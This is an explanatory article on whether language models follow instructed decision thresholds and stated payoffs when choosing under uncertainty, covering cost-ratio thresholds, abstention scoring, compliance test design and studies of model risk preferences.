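# Whether language models follow instructed decision rules and stated payoffs when choosing under uncertainty

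## What does it mean to follow a stated payoff?

People now use language models to recommend actions as well as to answer questions. Many of these actions are choices under uncertainty, such as whether to order a medical test, or whether to answer a question when the answer may be wrong. Along with the evidence, a user can give the model an instruction about how to decide. The instruction may be a decision rule, which fixes the action for each probability ("order the test if the chance of disease exceeds 20%"), or a stated payoff, which assigns a gain or loss to each outcome and leaves the model to calculate which action is best. A model follows the instruction if it picks the action that the rule or the payoffs require, given the probabilities the model itself assigns to the outcomes.

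Suppose a model reads a patient's record and estimates a 15% chance of a disease. The clinic has written in the prompt that missing the disease is ten times as bad as ordering a needless test, so a needless test counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 10. The average loss is 1.5 without the test (15% of 10) and 0.85 with it (85% of 1). The model should recommend the test, even though the patient probably doesn't have the disease. If the clinic had written that the two errors were equally bad, the average loss for the same patient would be 0.15 without the test and 0.85 with it, so the model should recommend against testing.

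The recommendation combines a belief (the 15%), utilities (the costs), and an action (the test). Utilities are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the recommended action is the one with the highest total. Costs are utilities with the sign reversed, so the action with the lowest expected cost is also the one with the highest expected utility.

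Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use "belief" to mean a single number, inferred from some of a model's outputs, that helps an observer predict its other outputs. They leave open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense. The simplest way to get this number is to ask the model for a probability, and the answer is called its elicited belief.

The model's probability estimate should not depend on the utilities. When the clinic raises the penalty for a miss from 1 to 10, it gives the model no new information about the patient, so the 15% should not change. Researchers on this subject call such a change belief distortion. A related problem arises in medicine's own calculations. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that the standard method assumes probabilities and utilities are independent. That assumption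 fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot, because the event is then counted twice.

### Where the threshold comes from

The clinic's example generalises. Let p be the probability of disease, F the cost of a false alarm (acting when there was no need) and M the cost of a miss (failing to act when there was). Acting goes wrong only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding back goes wrong only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × M. Set the two equal and solve for p:

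(1 − p) × F = p × M, so p = F / (F + M)

This is the decision threshold, the probability above which the model should act and below which it should hold back. When F = 1 and M = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the model should act on a patient whose probability is 15%. When F = M, the threshold is 50%, so the model should hold back for the same patient.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm (M/F), the threshold is 1/(1 + r), so multiplying both costs by a hundred doesn't change it. In one item from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a college must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is again 9.1%. The tests use five pairs of costs,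 ranging from a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss to a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives thresholds from 91% down to 9%.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the threshold idea into medicine in 1975. As Djulbegovic and colleagues present it, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, because a miss loses B and a false alarm causes H. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) has a machine learning classifier assign each case to the class with the lowest expected cost, given a table of costs for every kind of error. A language model has to work out those costs from a sentence rather than read them from a table.

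A user can state payoffs in many ways, including as a mix of gains and losses. Yamin and colleagues note that these reduce to the same two numbers, the loss from a miss and the loss from a false alarm. Each loss is the best payoff available in that state of the world minus the payoff of the action taken. Suppose testing an ill patient is worth 8 and not testing one is worth −2, while testing a healthy patient is worth 0 and not testing one is worth 1. The loss is then 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, so the threshold is again 9.1%.

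Smolin and Wilder use three wordings of an instruction that should all lead to the same choice. For example, a user can tell the model to act if the probability exceeds 20%, or that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins 4 points if the event occurs and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 20%. The three wordings are equivalent for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who takes the points at face value. Someone who especially dislikes losing might turn down the bet at 25% and still be consistent, and Smolin and Wilder decline to call this irrational. An explicit threshold is stricter because a dislike of losing doesn't justify departing from it, so a model that ignores the threshold has failed more clearly than one that turns down the bet.

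A stated payoff can also be incomplete. If the college states that a missed dropout costs 1,000 but doesn't give the cost of needless support, the model has no threshold to apply. Yamin and colleagues count a reply as correct in that case if it gives a probability, notes which cost is missing, and makes no decision.

### Answering or abstaining

The same arithmetic applies when a language model chooses whether to answer a question or abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading encourages confident falsehoods, and proposes that each question state the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

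Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and an abstention earn 0. If the model's probability of being correct is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average. This beats zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. This is the same as the earlier formula if a wrong answer is a false alarm that loses L points, and abstaining on a question the model would have got right is a miss that loses 1 point.

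The scoring rule can also reward abstention instead of penalizing mistakes. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t, a number between 0 and 1, for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so the model should answer when p exceeds t. The researchers preferred this version for their experiments because finding the threshold takes no algebra. A third variant, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

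At a threshold of 75% the three schemes look like this:

| Scheme | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Average gain from answering instead of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 | 4p − 3 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | p − 0.75 |
| Centred on abstaining | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | p − 0.75 |

Every entry in the last column turns positive at p = 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each score in the second row gives the third, and dividing the third by 0.25 gives the first. A model that follows the rule will therefore answer the same questions under all three. The scores are harder to compare. Moon (2026) observes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that when the scheme rewards abstention, the possible gain over always abstaining shrinks as t rises. At t = 0.9, a model that answered everything correctly would score only 0.1 points more per question than one that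 never answered, compared with 1 point more under the matching penalty scheme.

Medical decisions sometimes include an option to abstain. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision, with a separate penalty for deferring. Adding the option to defer replaces the single probability threshold with two. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 0.5 for deferring, ruling the disease out has the lowest expected penalty when its probability is below 5%, diagnosing it does above 50%, and deferring does in between. The best choice for a patient with a 15% chance of disease is therefore to defer, whereas without that option it would be to diagnose.

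### Accuracy, defaults and compliance

A model can make a poor recommendation because its beliefs are inaccurate, because its preferences differ from the user's when nobody has told it what to value, or because it fails to carry out an objective the user has stated. Only the last is a failure of compliance. A model complies when it chooses as the stated rule or payoffs require, given its own beliefs.

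Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the threshold, even if that probability is inaccurate. Suppose the disease occurs in only 5% of patients like the one in the clinic, but the model puts the chance at 15%. If a miss is penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the model orders the test. At the true 5%, testing is a mistake, with an expected loss of 0.95 against 0.5 for leaving the patient alone. The model has still complied, and the remedy is better medical knowledge or better calibration (probabilities that match how often things happen). A model that correctly reports 15% but advises against the test has an accurate belief and fails to act on it as the payoffs require. A scoring rule cannot fix inaccurate probabilities, because it gives the model a reason to answer only when success is likely enough, but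 no information about how likely success is.

A model can make the choice a stated payoff implies only because its default happens to match. Suppose a model orders a test for every patient above 5% risk, whatever the prompt says. It will choose correctly for the patient at 15% when the clinic says a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but it will still order the test when the clinic says the two errors are equally bad. A single correct choice is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the payoffs. Better evidence is how much its choices change when the payoffs change, so its behaviour when no payoffs are stated is needed as a baseline.

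In terms borrowed from economics, a model's stated preference is the objective or trade-off it states, for example that it treats a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm. Its revealed preference is the objective or cost ratio that best explains its choices. Either can differ from the ratio the user asked for. Compliance depends on whether the choices match the user's ratio, so a model can repeat the instruction perfectly and still fail to comply.

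A model's choices alone don't reveal its preferences because, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues stress, the same action can fit different views of how bad each error is, depending on the model's beliefs. If a model orders a test when it puts the chance of the condition at 15%, it is acting as though a miss were at least 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (0.85 divided by 0.15). If it put the chance at 50%, the same choice would show only that it rated a miss at least as bad as a false alarm. Researchers therefore ask for the probability as well as the decision, but even then they can recover only how bad one error is relative to the other, not how bad either is in absolute terms.

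The practical appeal of a stated payoff is that users can change a policy without changing the model. A bank that loses 200 on each fraudulent payment it lets through and 10 on each genuine payment it blocks should block any payment with more than about a 5% chance of fraud. If blocked customers start to leave for a competitor and the cost of a wrongful block rises to 50, the bank need only change that number in the prompt. The threshold then rises to 20%, so a payment with a 10% chance of fraud should now go through.

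In medicine, people can disagree about how much worse one error is than another. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, as requiring judgments of both probability and value. Two clinicians can agree on the chance of an emergency and still disagree about sending the patient to hospital. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the patient should go whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 11. If an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad, the patient should go only when the chance exceeds 10 in 11. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues hold that no single ratio is correct for everybody, and a crowded city hospital and an anxious parent may reasonably want different ones. A model given no ratio still acts on an implicit one, which varies from model to model. A hospital that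 switched model suppliers without stating its priorities could therefore change how many patients it refers without anyone having decided to. Writing the ratio into the prompt prevents this only if the model acts on it.

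## How is a test of compliance built and scored?

A test of compliance compares a model's belief about each case with its choice under the stated rule. The difficulty is collecting both without letting one influence the other.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues built such a test for emergency triage from 1,248 written patient descriptions. They asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs, thresholds or later decisions. In a separate conversation, with nothing carried over from the first, they asked for a triage recommendation under eight conditions. The baseline condition stated no priorities. Each of the others added a sentence about how serious a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Each patient's description stayed the same across conditions, so only the added sentence can explain a systematic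 change in the recommendations.

The fresh context matters because seeing a probability first can change a model's decision. When Yamin, Tang and colleagues included models' own earlier estimates in requests for a diagnosis, the models became more decisive, and the costs that best explained their choices changed substantially. A model that has already chosen may also report a probability that makes its choice look reasonable.

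Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues ask the model for a probability with and without payoffs. They first show it only the evidence, ask five times, and average the answers. They then open a new context with the same evidence and a set of payoffs, and ask for both a choice and a probability. A gap between the two probabilities indicates belief distortion. A choice that doesn't fit the later probability indicates a failure to apply the payoffs.

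### Three prompts that require the same choice

A model may follow one wording of a payoff and not another. To detect this, Smolin and Wilder group three equivalent wordings into matched sets. In their medical cases, the model reads a short patient profile, with details such as age, smoking and body mass index, and decides whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. For a given number r, the three wordings are a threshold of 1/(r + 1), a miss that is r times as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins r points or loses 1.

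Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives twelve decisions per patient. In a thirteenth prompt, they asked for a screening decision without stating a rule. They also asked for the likelihood of disease as a number, as a range and on a verbal scale. They collected these 16 answers for 500 cases in each of three fields: disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments.

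Suppose the model puts the chance of disease at 15% and r is 9. The threshold is 10%, so the model should screen. Under the cost wording, leaving the patient unscreened costs 1.35 on average (15% of 9) and screening costs 0.85 (85% of 1), so it should again screen. The bet is worth 1.35 − 0.85 = 0.50 points on average, so the model should accept it. The bet earns as much as screening saves, so a model that takes the numbers at face value has equally strong reasons to screen and to accept the bet.

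For this patient, the required choice changes once as r rises:

| r | Threshold | Average value of the bet at 15% | Required choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.55 | Don't screen; decline the bet |
| 4 | 20% | −0.25 | Don't screen; decline the bet |
| 9 | 10% | +0.50 | Screen; accept the bet |
| 19 | 5% | +2.00 | Screen; accept the bet |

A model can nevertheless screen the patient under the threshold and cost wordings at r = 9 but turn down the bet. This would happen if it applied a 10% threshold to screening but accepted the bet only above 25%. Its answers would then differ only for patients with a probability between 10% and 25%. At 5% it would refuse all three versions and at 40% it would accept all three, as a compliant model would. A test therefore needs many cases with beliefs close to the thresholds.

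The stated ratios should also include some that treat a miss as the worse error and some that treat a false alarm as worse. All four of Smolin and Wilder's values treat a miss as worse, so they can't reveal a model that becomes readier to act whenever a prompt mentions how serious errors are. The triage ratios can, because some of them treat a false alarm as worse.

Prompts meant to be equivalent can easily differ by mistake. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues recalculate the threshold from every finished prompt to confirm that new wording hasn't changed the problem. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had models play a game in five languages using templates from an earlier project. The Arabic and Chinese templates listed penalties but told the players to maximize a reward. The researchers kept this error and treated the five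 languages as five different prompts, because the contradictory instruction could cause a difference between languages.

### Scoring the choices

The simplest score is the share of choices that contradict the model's own belief. Declining to screen the patient at 15% when r is 9 counts as one contradiction. This share can be low even for a model that ignores the payoffs. For example, a model might put five patients at 3%, 7%, 15%, 25% and 50%, and decide whether to screen each one at all four thresholds. If it screens everyone above 10% regardless of the stated payoffs, it contradicts its own belief in only 4 of the 20 decisions and appears to be 80% compliant.

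The same thing happened in a test of real models. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain and varied the penalty for a wrong answer up to 100 points. The models answered almost every question at every penalty. Their choices still agreed well with their stated confidence at penalties of 5 or less, where answering was usually the correct choice. At penalties of 10 or more, their choices agreed much less with their stated confidence on the harder question sets.

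#### Fitted thresholds and cost ratios

A fitted threshold can expose such a habit. For each stated ratio, the researcher plots the model's belief in each case against whether it acted. Perfect compliance produces a step, with no action below the threshold and action in every case above it. Real choices are less tidy, so researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve and find the probability at which the model acts half the time. Smolin and Wilder do this in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50% and negative below it. The curve is

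log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of the belief

The model acts half the time when the right-hand side is zero, so the threshold has log-odds of −a/b. Suppose the prompt sets r to 9 and the fit gives an intercept a of 1.5 and a slope b of 1. The threshold then has log-odds of −1.5, which means odds of 0.223. That is a probability of 0.223/1.223, or about 18%, compared with the instructed threshold of 10%.

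The 18.2% threshold also gives a recovered cost ratio of 0.818/0.182, or about 4.5. The model is acting as though a miss were 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which is half the ratio stated in the prompt.

Whether this is partial compliance depends on the baseline, which is the ratio that fits the model's choices when the prompt states no costs. If the baseline is also 4.5, the instruction had no effect. If it is 2, the instruction moved the model part of the way to 9. Yamin, Tang and colleagues measure this movement on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the ratio counts as an equal step. On that scale, going from 2 to 4.5 covers about 54% of the distance from 2 to 9. They count a model that covers between 80% and 120% of the distance as approximately on target.

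The threshold alone doesn't show how sharply choices change around it. With a slope of 1, the model in the example would act on 44% of the patients it puts at 15% and 66% of those it puts at 30%. With an intercept of 15 and a slope of 10, the threshold would still be 18%, but the model would act on 9% of the first group and more than 99% of the second. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) report the position of the curve as a model's risk attitude and the slope as its sensitivity to risk, using tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. The five models other than Grok 4 kept the same order from most to least cautious across the three tasks. The order by slope changed from task to task, so a model that responds sharply in one setting may respond weakly in another.

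A single score that combines position and slope is hard to interpret. Moon measures how much a model's choices respond to a stated threshold, where 0 means no response and 1 means a perfect step. A model with exactly the right thresholds but a slope of 1 would score only 0.22.

When a model can also defer, a single threshold no longer describes its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues instead assume that the model usually picks the option with the lowest expected cost, and search for the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a deferral that make its observed choices most probable. This method produces a set of costs even when the choices are incoherent, so they check how many of the choices those costs reproduce. For four models that were given no costs, the share ranged from 61% to 82%. Even a high share can mislead, because many different sets of costs can reproduce the choices of a model that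 defers on nearly every patient.

#### Points, regret and reversals

Users care most about the points or costs that result from a model's choices, but these depend on the model's knowledge as well as its compliance. When Moon forced twelve versions of small open models to answer every question, their accuracy was only 35% to 61%.

Regret isolates the decision. It is the expected value of the best choice minus the expected value of the choice the model made, and Wang and colleagues calculate both from the model's own stated confidence. If a wrong answer loses L points, then whenever the model makes the wrong choice between answering and abstaining,

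regret = (1 + L) × the distance between confidence and threshold

Suppose the model is 60% confident and the penalty L for a wrong answer is 9, so the threshold for answering is 90%. Answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a regret of 3. With a penalty of 99, the regret is 39. Most of that increase comes from the size of the penalty, so Wang and colleagues also divide the regret by 1 + L, which gives 0.30 and 0.39.

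Unlike the share of contradictions, regret gives less weight to close calls. Declining the r = 9 bet gives up 0.5 points at a belief of 15% but only 0.1 at 11%. But a model with the wrong threshold can have very little regret if few cases fall near it. Regret calculated from an inaccurate belief also differs from the user's actual loss.

Moon uses another check that doesn't require the model to report a probability. As the rule becomes stricter, a compliant model may stop answering a question but should never start. If it declines a question at a threshold of 50%, it shouldn't answer the same question at 90%. A model that won't screen a patient at a 5% threshold shouldn't screen that patient at 10%. No single fixed belief can justify such a reversal, so the check works even when the researcher doesn't trust the model's stated probabilities. But passing it proves little, since a model that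 always answers or always abstains would pass.

All these scores depend on how researchers handle unreadable replies. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could extract all 16 answers, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but at least 95% of the cases for most models. If a model refused to bet on a person's illness, this procedure would drop that patient's case, and the score would not reflect the refusal.

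### Other explanations for a mismatch

A model can take a stated payoff into account and still make the wrong choice. It may be risk-averse, preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff.

Risk aversion can explain a refused bet but not, as noted earlier, a departure from an explicit threshold. The cost wording adds another check because risk aversion has the opposite effect there. Leaving the patient unscreened risks a loss of 9, while screening risks a loss of only 1, so a risk-averse model should screen even at probabilities somewhat below 10%. Risk aversion therefore predicts a threshold above 10% for the bet and below 10% for the costs, and can't explain a threshold of 25% under both.

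Risk aversion varies by model. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens (points with no outside value) and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.1 when playing for itself and 8.0 when playing for a person. In a separate test with dollars, four frontier models became more cautious as the gamble's average value rose from $10 to $10 million.

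*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also reports a preference for certainty. Most models took the gamble on only 11% to 38% of trials when both options had the same average value. Risk aversion may therefore explain why some models refuse bets. It changes with the stakes and with who benefits, so a researcher can't measure it once and make the same correction in every test.

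Sampling noise could also explain a gap between the two probabilities. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce 12% on one run and 18% on the next. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues calculate how large a gap this randomness would create if the model's belief hadn't changed. If single reports have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in both contexts, the mean of five reports will differ from one later report by about 4.4 points on average. Only a larger gap is evidence of belief distortion. They measure the noise rather than switch it off because providers of commercial models often hide the setting that controls it.

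For choices, the equivalent control is to repeat the prompt. Sun and colleagues grouped trials in which a model reported similar levels of risk and measured how often it made its most common decision. The average ranged from 80% for Grok 4 to 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a single contradictory choice is more informative for some models than for others. Recovered cost ratios are less sensitive to random error. When Yamin, Tang and colleagues added random errors that shifted beliefs by about 10%, the median baseline ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Reversals are more sensitive, since one random change in a choice can create one. Moon reduced this risk by having the models always pick the most probable next word, but a small change in the prompt can still change a close decision.

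The stakes may also have changed the model's belief. A model might report a probability of 15% from the patient's profile alone, then 8% after seeing the bet, and decline the bet. That choice is consistent with 8%, so it isn't counted as a contradiction. Comparing the two probabilities reveals the distortion, but only shows that the failure is in the belief rather than the choice.

In Wang and colleagues' test, stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, so a change in stated confidence can't explain why the models failed to abstain. But Wang and colleagues concede that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. Moon tried to avoid this problem by printing the probability of being correct in the prompt. Two of the four model families still gave their own assessment about as much weight as the printed number, so printing it doesn't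 fully control the belief behind a decision.

The last objection is that a model receives no real money for its choices. Economists pay participants according to their choices to give them a reason to care about the stated payoffs. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether this matters by removing the payment scheme from its prompts, and a GPT model's score for consistent choices under risk fell by only 0.004. But a model can choose consistently without following the stated payoffs, so this result doesn't settle the objection.

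A better control is to multiply every payoff by the same number, which leaves the best choice unchanged. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 in 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. The size of the numbers can therefore influence a model's choices even when it doesn't affect which choice is best. A compliance test can apply this control by stating costs of 1 and 9 in one prompt and 100 and 900 in another.

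The opposite control changes the incentive itself, which should change the choices. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* describes a 2026 bargaining experiment in which twelve models could accept an offer or reject it for a stated payoff. Only one model set its rejection threshold where that payoff required. Another accepted every offer, taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. An average rejection rate can hide this kind of failure, because a model that never responds to the payoffs may happen to have the expected average.

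Described consequences do affect models' choices somewhat. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine a person's money, or how much computing power or behavioural steering an AI system received. Eight of the nine models changed their choices in at least one comparison, mostly towards caution. But a model can comply without wanting the reward, just as a hospital employee can apply the hospital's cost ratio without being paid for each correct referral. The objection is much stronger against using these tests to discover what a model itself values.

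The controls leave one ambiguity. Han and colleagues point out that the theory predicts unchanged behaviour only if the stated penalties are all that matters to the player, and the story around the game may introduce other considerations, as may a medical prompt. If a model keeps screening low-risk patients after the user has set a high penalty for false alarms, it has failed to comply, but its choices alone don't show whether it overlooked the penalty or gave priority to medical caution.

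## Do models pick the better gamble when the odds are given?

When a prompt states every probability and payoff, a model can find the option with the higher average payoff by arithmetic alone, and recent models usually choose that option. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5.2 took the gamble on 99% of trials when it was worth more on average than the sure alternative, and on 3% when it was worth less. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 84% and 11%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, took 83% of the favourable gambles but also 54% of the unfavourable ones.

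Choices like these show that a model can find the better gamble, but they may only reflect how it chooses by default. Many experiments on gambles don't include an instruction about what to maximize, so they can't show whether the model would follow one.

### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people. They built all their questions from three pairs of options:

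| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each pair also appeared with losses instead of gains, which reverses the better choice. The researchers swapped the order of the options and asked for a letter alone, a letter with a one-sentence explanation, or a letter with a short mathematical explanation. They asked each model every question ten times.

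Ge and colleagues compared each model with a benchmark that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. They calculated how often the model picked a given option in each version of a question, then correlated those frequencies with the benchmark's choices, so that a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models trained to work through a problem before answering, scored between 0.86 and 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers class as conversational, all scored below 0.5. People scored 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people are known to depart from the benchmark.

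Reasoning models chose almost the same way regardless of which option came first, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and what explanation the prompt requested. Changing any of these had a large effect on conversational models' choices, which were more sensitive to order and to gain or loss framing than people's choices were.

Ge and colleagues also estimated how reliably each model chooses the option it values more, on a scale from near 0 (random choice) to a cap of 1,000. GPT-5.1 scored 1,000 for gains and 802 for losses. GPT-4.1 scored 205 for gains but 0.01 for losses, so its choices between losses looked random. A model that always chose the first option listed would get a similar score, because each option comes first half the time. The estimated risk preferences differed much less between the groups, so on these gambles the conversational models were mainly less reliable, not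 more cautious.

In another version of the task, the models saw 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of the odds, so they had to estimate the odds before comparing the options. The reliability score for gains fell from 1,000 to 460 for GPT-5.1, from 221 to 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 27 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open reasoning model, fell from 1,000 to 7, so training in reasoning doesn't always prevent the drop. Many models did better with 100 past payoffs than with 20, which suggests the length of the list didn't cause the drop. People, by contrast, moved closer to the benchmark when they saw past payoffs instead of odds.

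Open models help explain the split, because developers release versions of the same model trained for different purposes. The general version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. In the Olmo 3 family, conversational and reasoning models already differed after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The later stages had no systematic effect.

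Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for general claims, and the pairs differ in how much a mistake costs. Choosing the worse gamble loses 36 cents on average in the first pair and $500 in the second. More importantly for judging compliance, no prompt told the models what to maximize. The reasoning models chose the higher average payoff without being asked, so an instruction to do so would have changed little.

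The order of the options still affects at least one of the strongest models. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four of these models on the 50% chance of 20 tokens described earlier. Swapping the order changed the value Claude Opus 5 placed on the gamble by almost a full token, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

### Choosing a portfolio for someone else

Most investments with a higher average return also carry more risk, so arithmetic alone can't determine which is better. The choice also depends on how much extra return makes up for the risk. If the prompt doesn't specify that, the model uses its own default.

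Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this default in twelve models. They described two annual portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) and asked for a one-letter reply, so the models could not reason first.

The first test was whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. When they preferred A to B and B to C, eleven of the models also preferred A to C in at least 95% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 86%.

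Features with no economic meaning also affected the choices. Offered two identical portfolios, most models nearly always picked the same letter. On a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 means always choosing the same letter, GPT-4o scored 0.009. In another test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals, which should not affect the odds of choosing one original over the other. A score of 1 means those odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.50, and Gemma 4 averaged 0.12.

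The order in which options are listed matters little when one is clearly better. For the seven open models in the study, order decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It decided 42% of the choices between portfolios of about equal value to the model, where a mistake does little harm, but also 14% of the choices that required a real trade-off between return and risk.

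When Buchanan and Foster had four of the models explain their thinking before choosing, the position bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of picking the first of two equally attractive portfolios rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the benchmark, but asking for a mathematical one often undid part of the gain. Prompting a model to reason evidently works less well than training it to reason.

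To estimate each model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that it values a portfolio at

expected return − β × (expected return² + standard deviation²)

The number β measures risk aversion. When it is zero, only the expected return counts. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

These differences are large enough to affect an investor's returns. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The bracketed terms are 136 and 1,000, so the two portfolios have equal value when β is 4/864, or about 0.0046. GPT-4o mini, with an estimated β of 0.004, should prefer the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o, at 0.007, should prefer the safer one. An investor who cares only about average return would lose four percentage points of it a year by letting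 GPT-4o choose, and couldn't tell from its one-letter reply that the model's own caution was the reason.

A model can also guess at the risk attitude of the person it is choosing for. Mikaelson and colleagues told models to estimate a person's preferences but gave no information about that person. Kimi K3 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and 7.8 when playing for a person. GLM-5.2's valuation fell from 9.5 to 8.3. GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B gave about the same value in both cases. Extra caution suits only a cautious client, so none of these answers counts as following the client's wishes when those wishes haven't been stated.

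### What an instruction changes

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports an experiment in which five models played a game that loses money on average, with either a fixed bet or bets they chose themselves. Only some prompts stated that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximize expected value, which allows the comparison needed to test compliance.

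Without that statement, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt 76 percentage points more often when it chose its own bets than when the bet was fixed. With the statement, the gap was 40 points, so at least 40% of its games with free betting still ended in bankruptcy. A model that acted on the statement would never have bet. The gap fell from 20 points to 2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to about zero for Gemma 2 9B. Two GPT models had the best results of the five, but they almost never went bankrupt even without the statement, so their results don't show whether they would follow such an instruction against their own inclination.

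The same difficulty affects instructions to be cautious. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) had models set the reserve price in an auction, which is the lowest bid the seller will accept. A higher reserve can bring in more money but makes the item less likely to sell. Models set higher reserves when told to be risk-seeking. When told to be risk-averse, they set nearly the same reserves as with no instruction. The paper concludes that the models are conservative by default, but the average reserve would also have stayed the same if they had ignored the instruction to be cautious.

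A good test therefore uses an instruction that requires a different choice from the one the model would make without it. A model that treats a 50% chance of 20 tokens as worth 9.5 tokens will take that gamble over a sure 8 tokens, whether or not it is told to maximize the average payoff. If the user instead says they would rather have any sure amount above 7 tokens than gamble, the model has to take the 8 tokens to comply, so its choice shows whether it followed the instruction.

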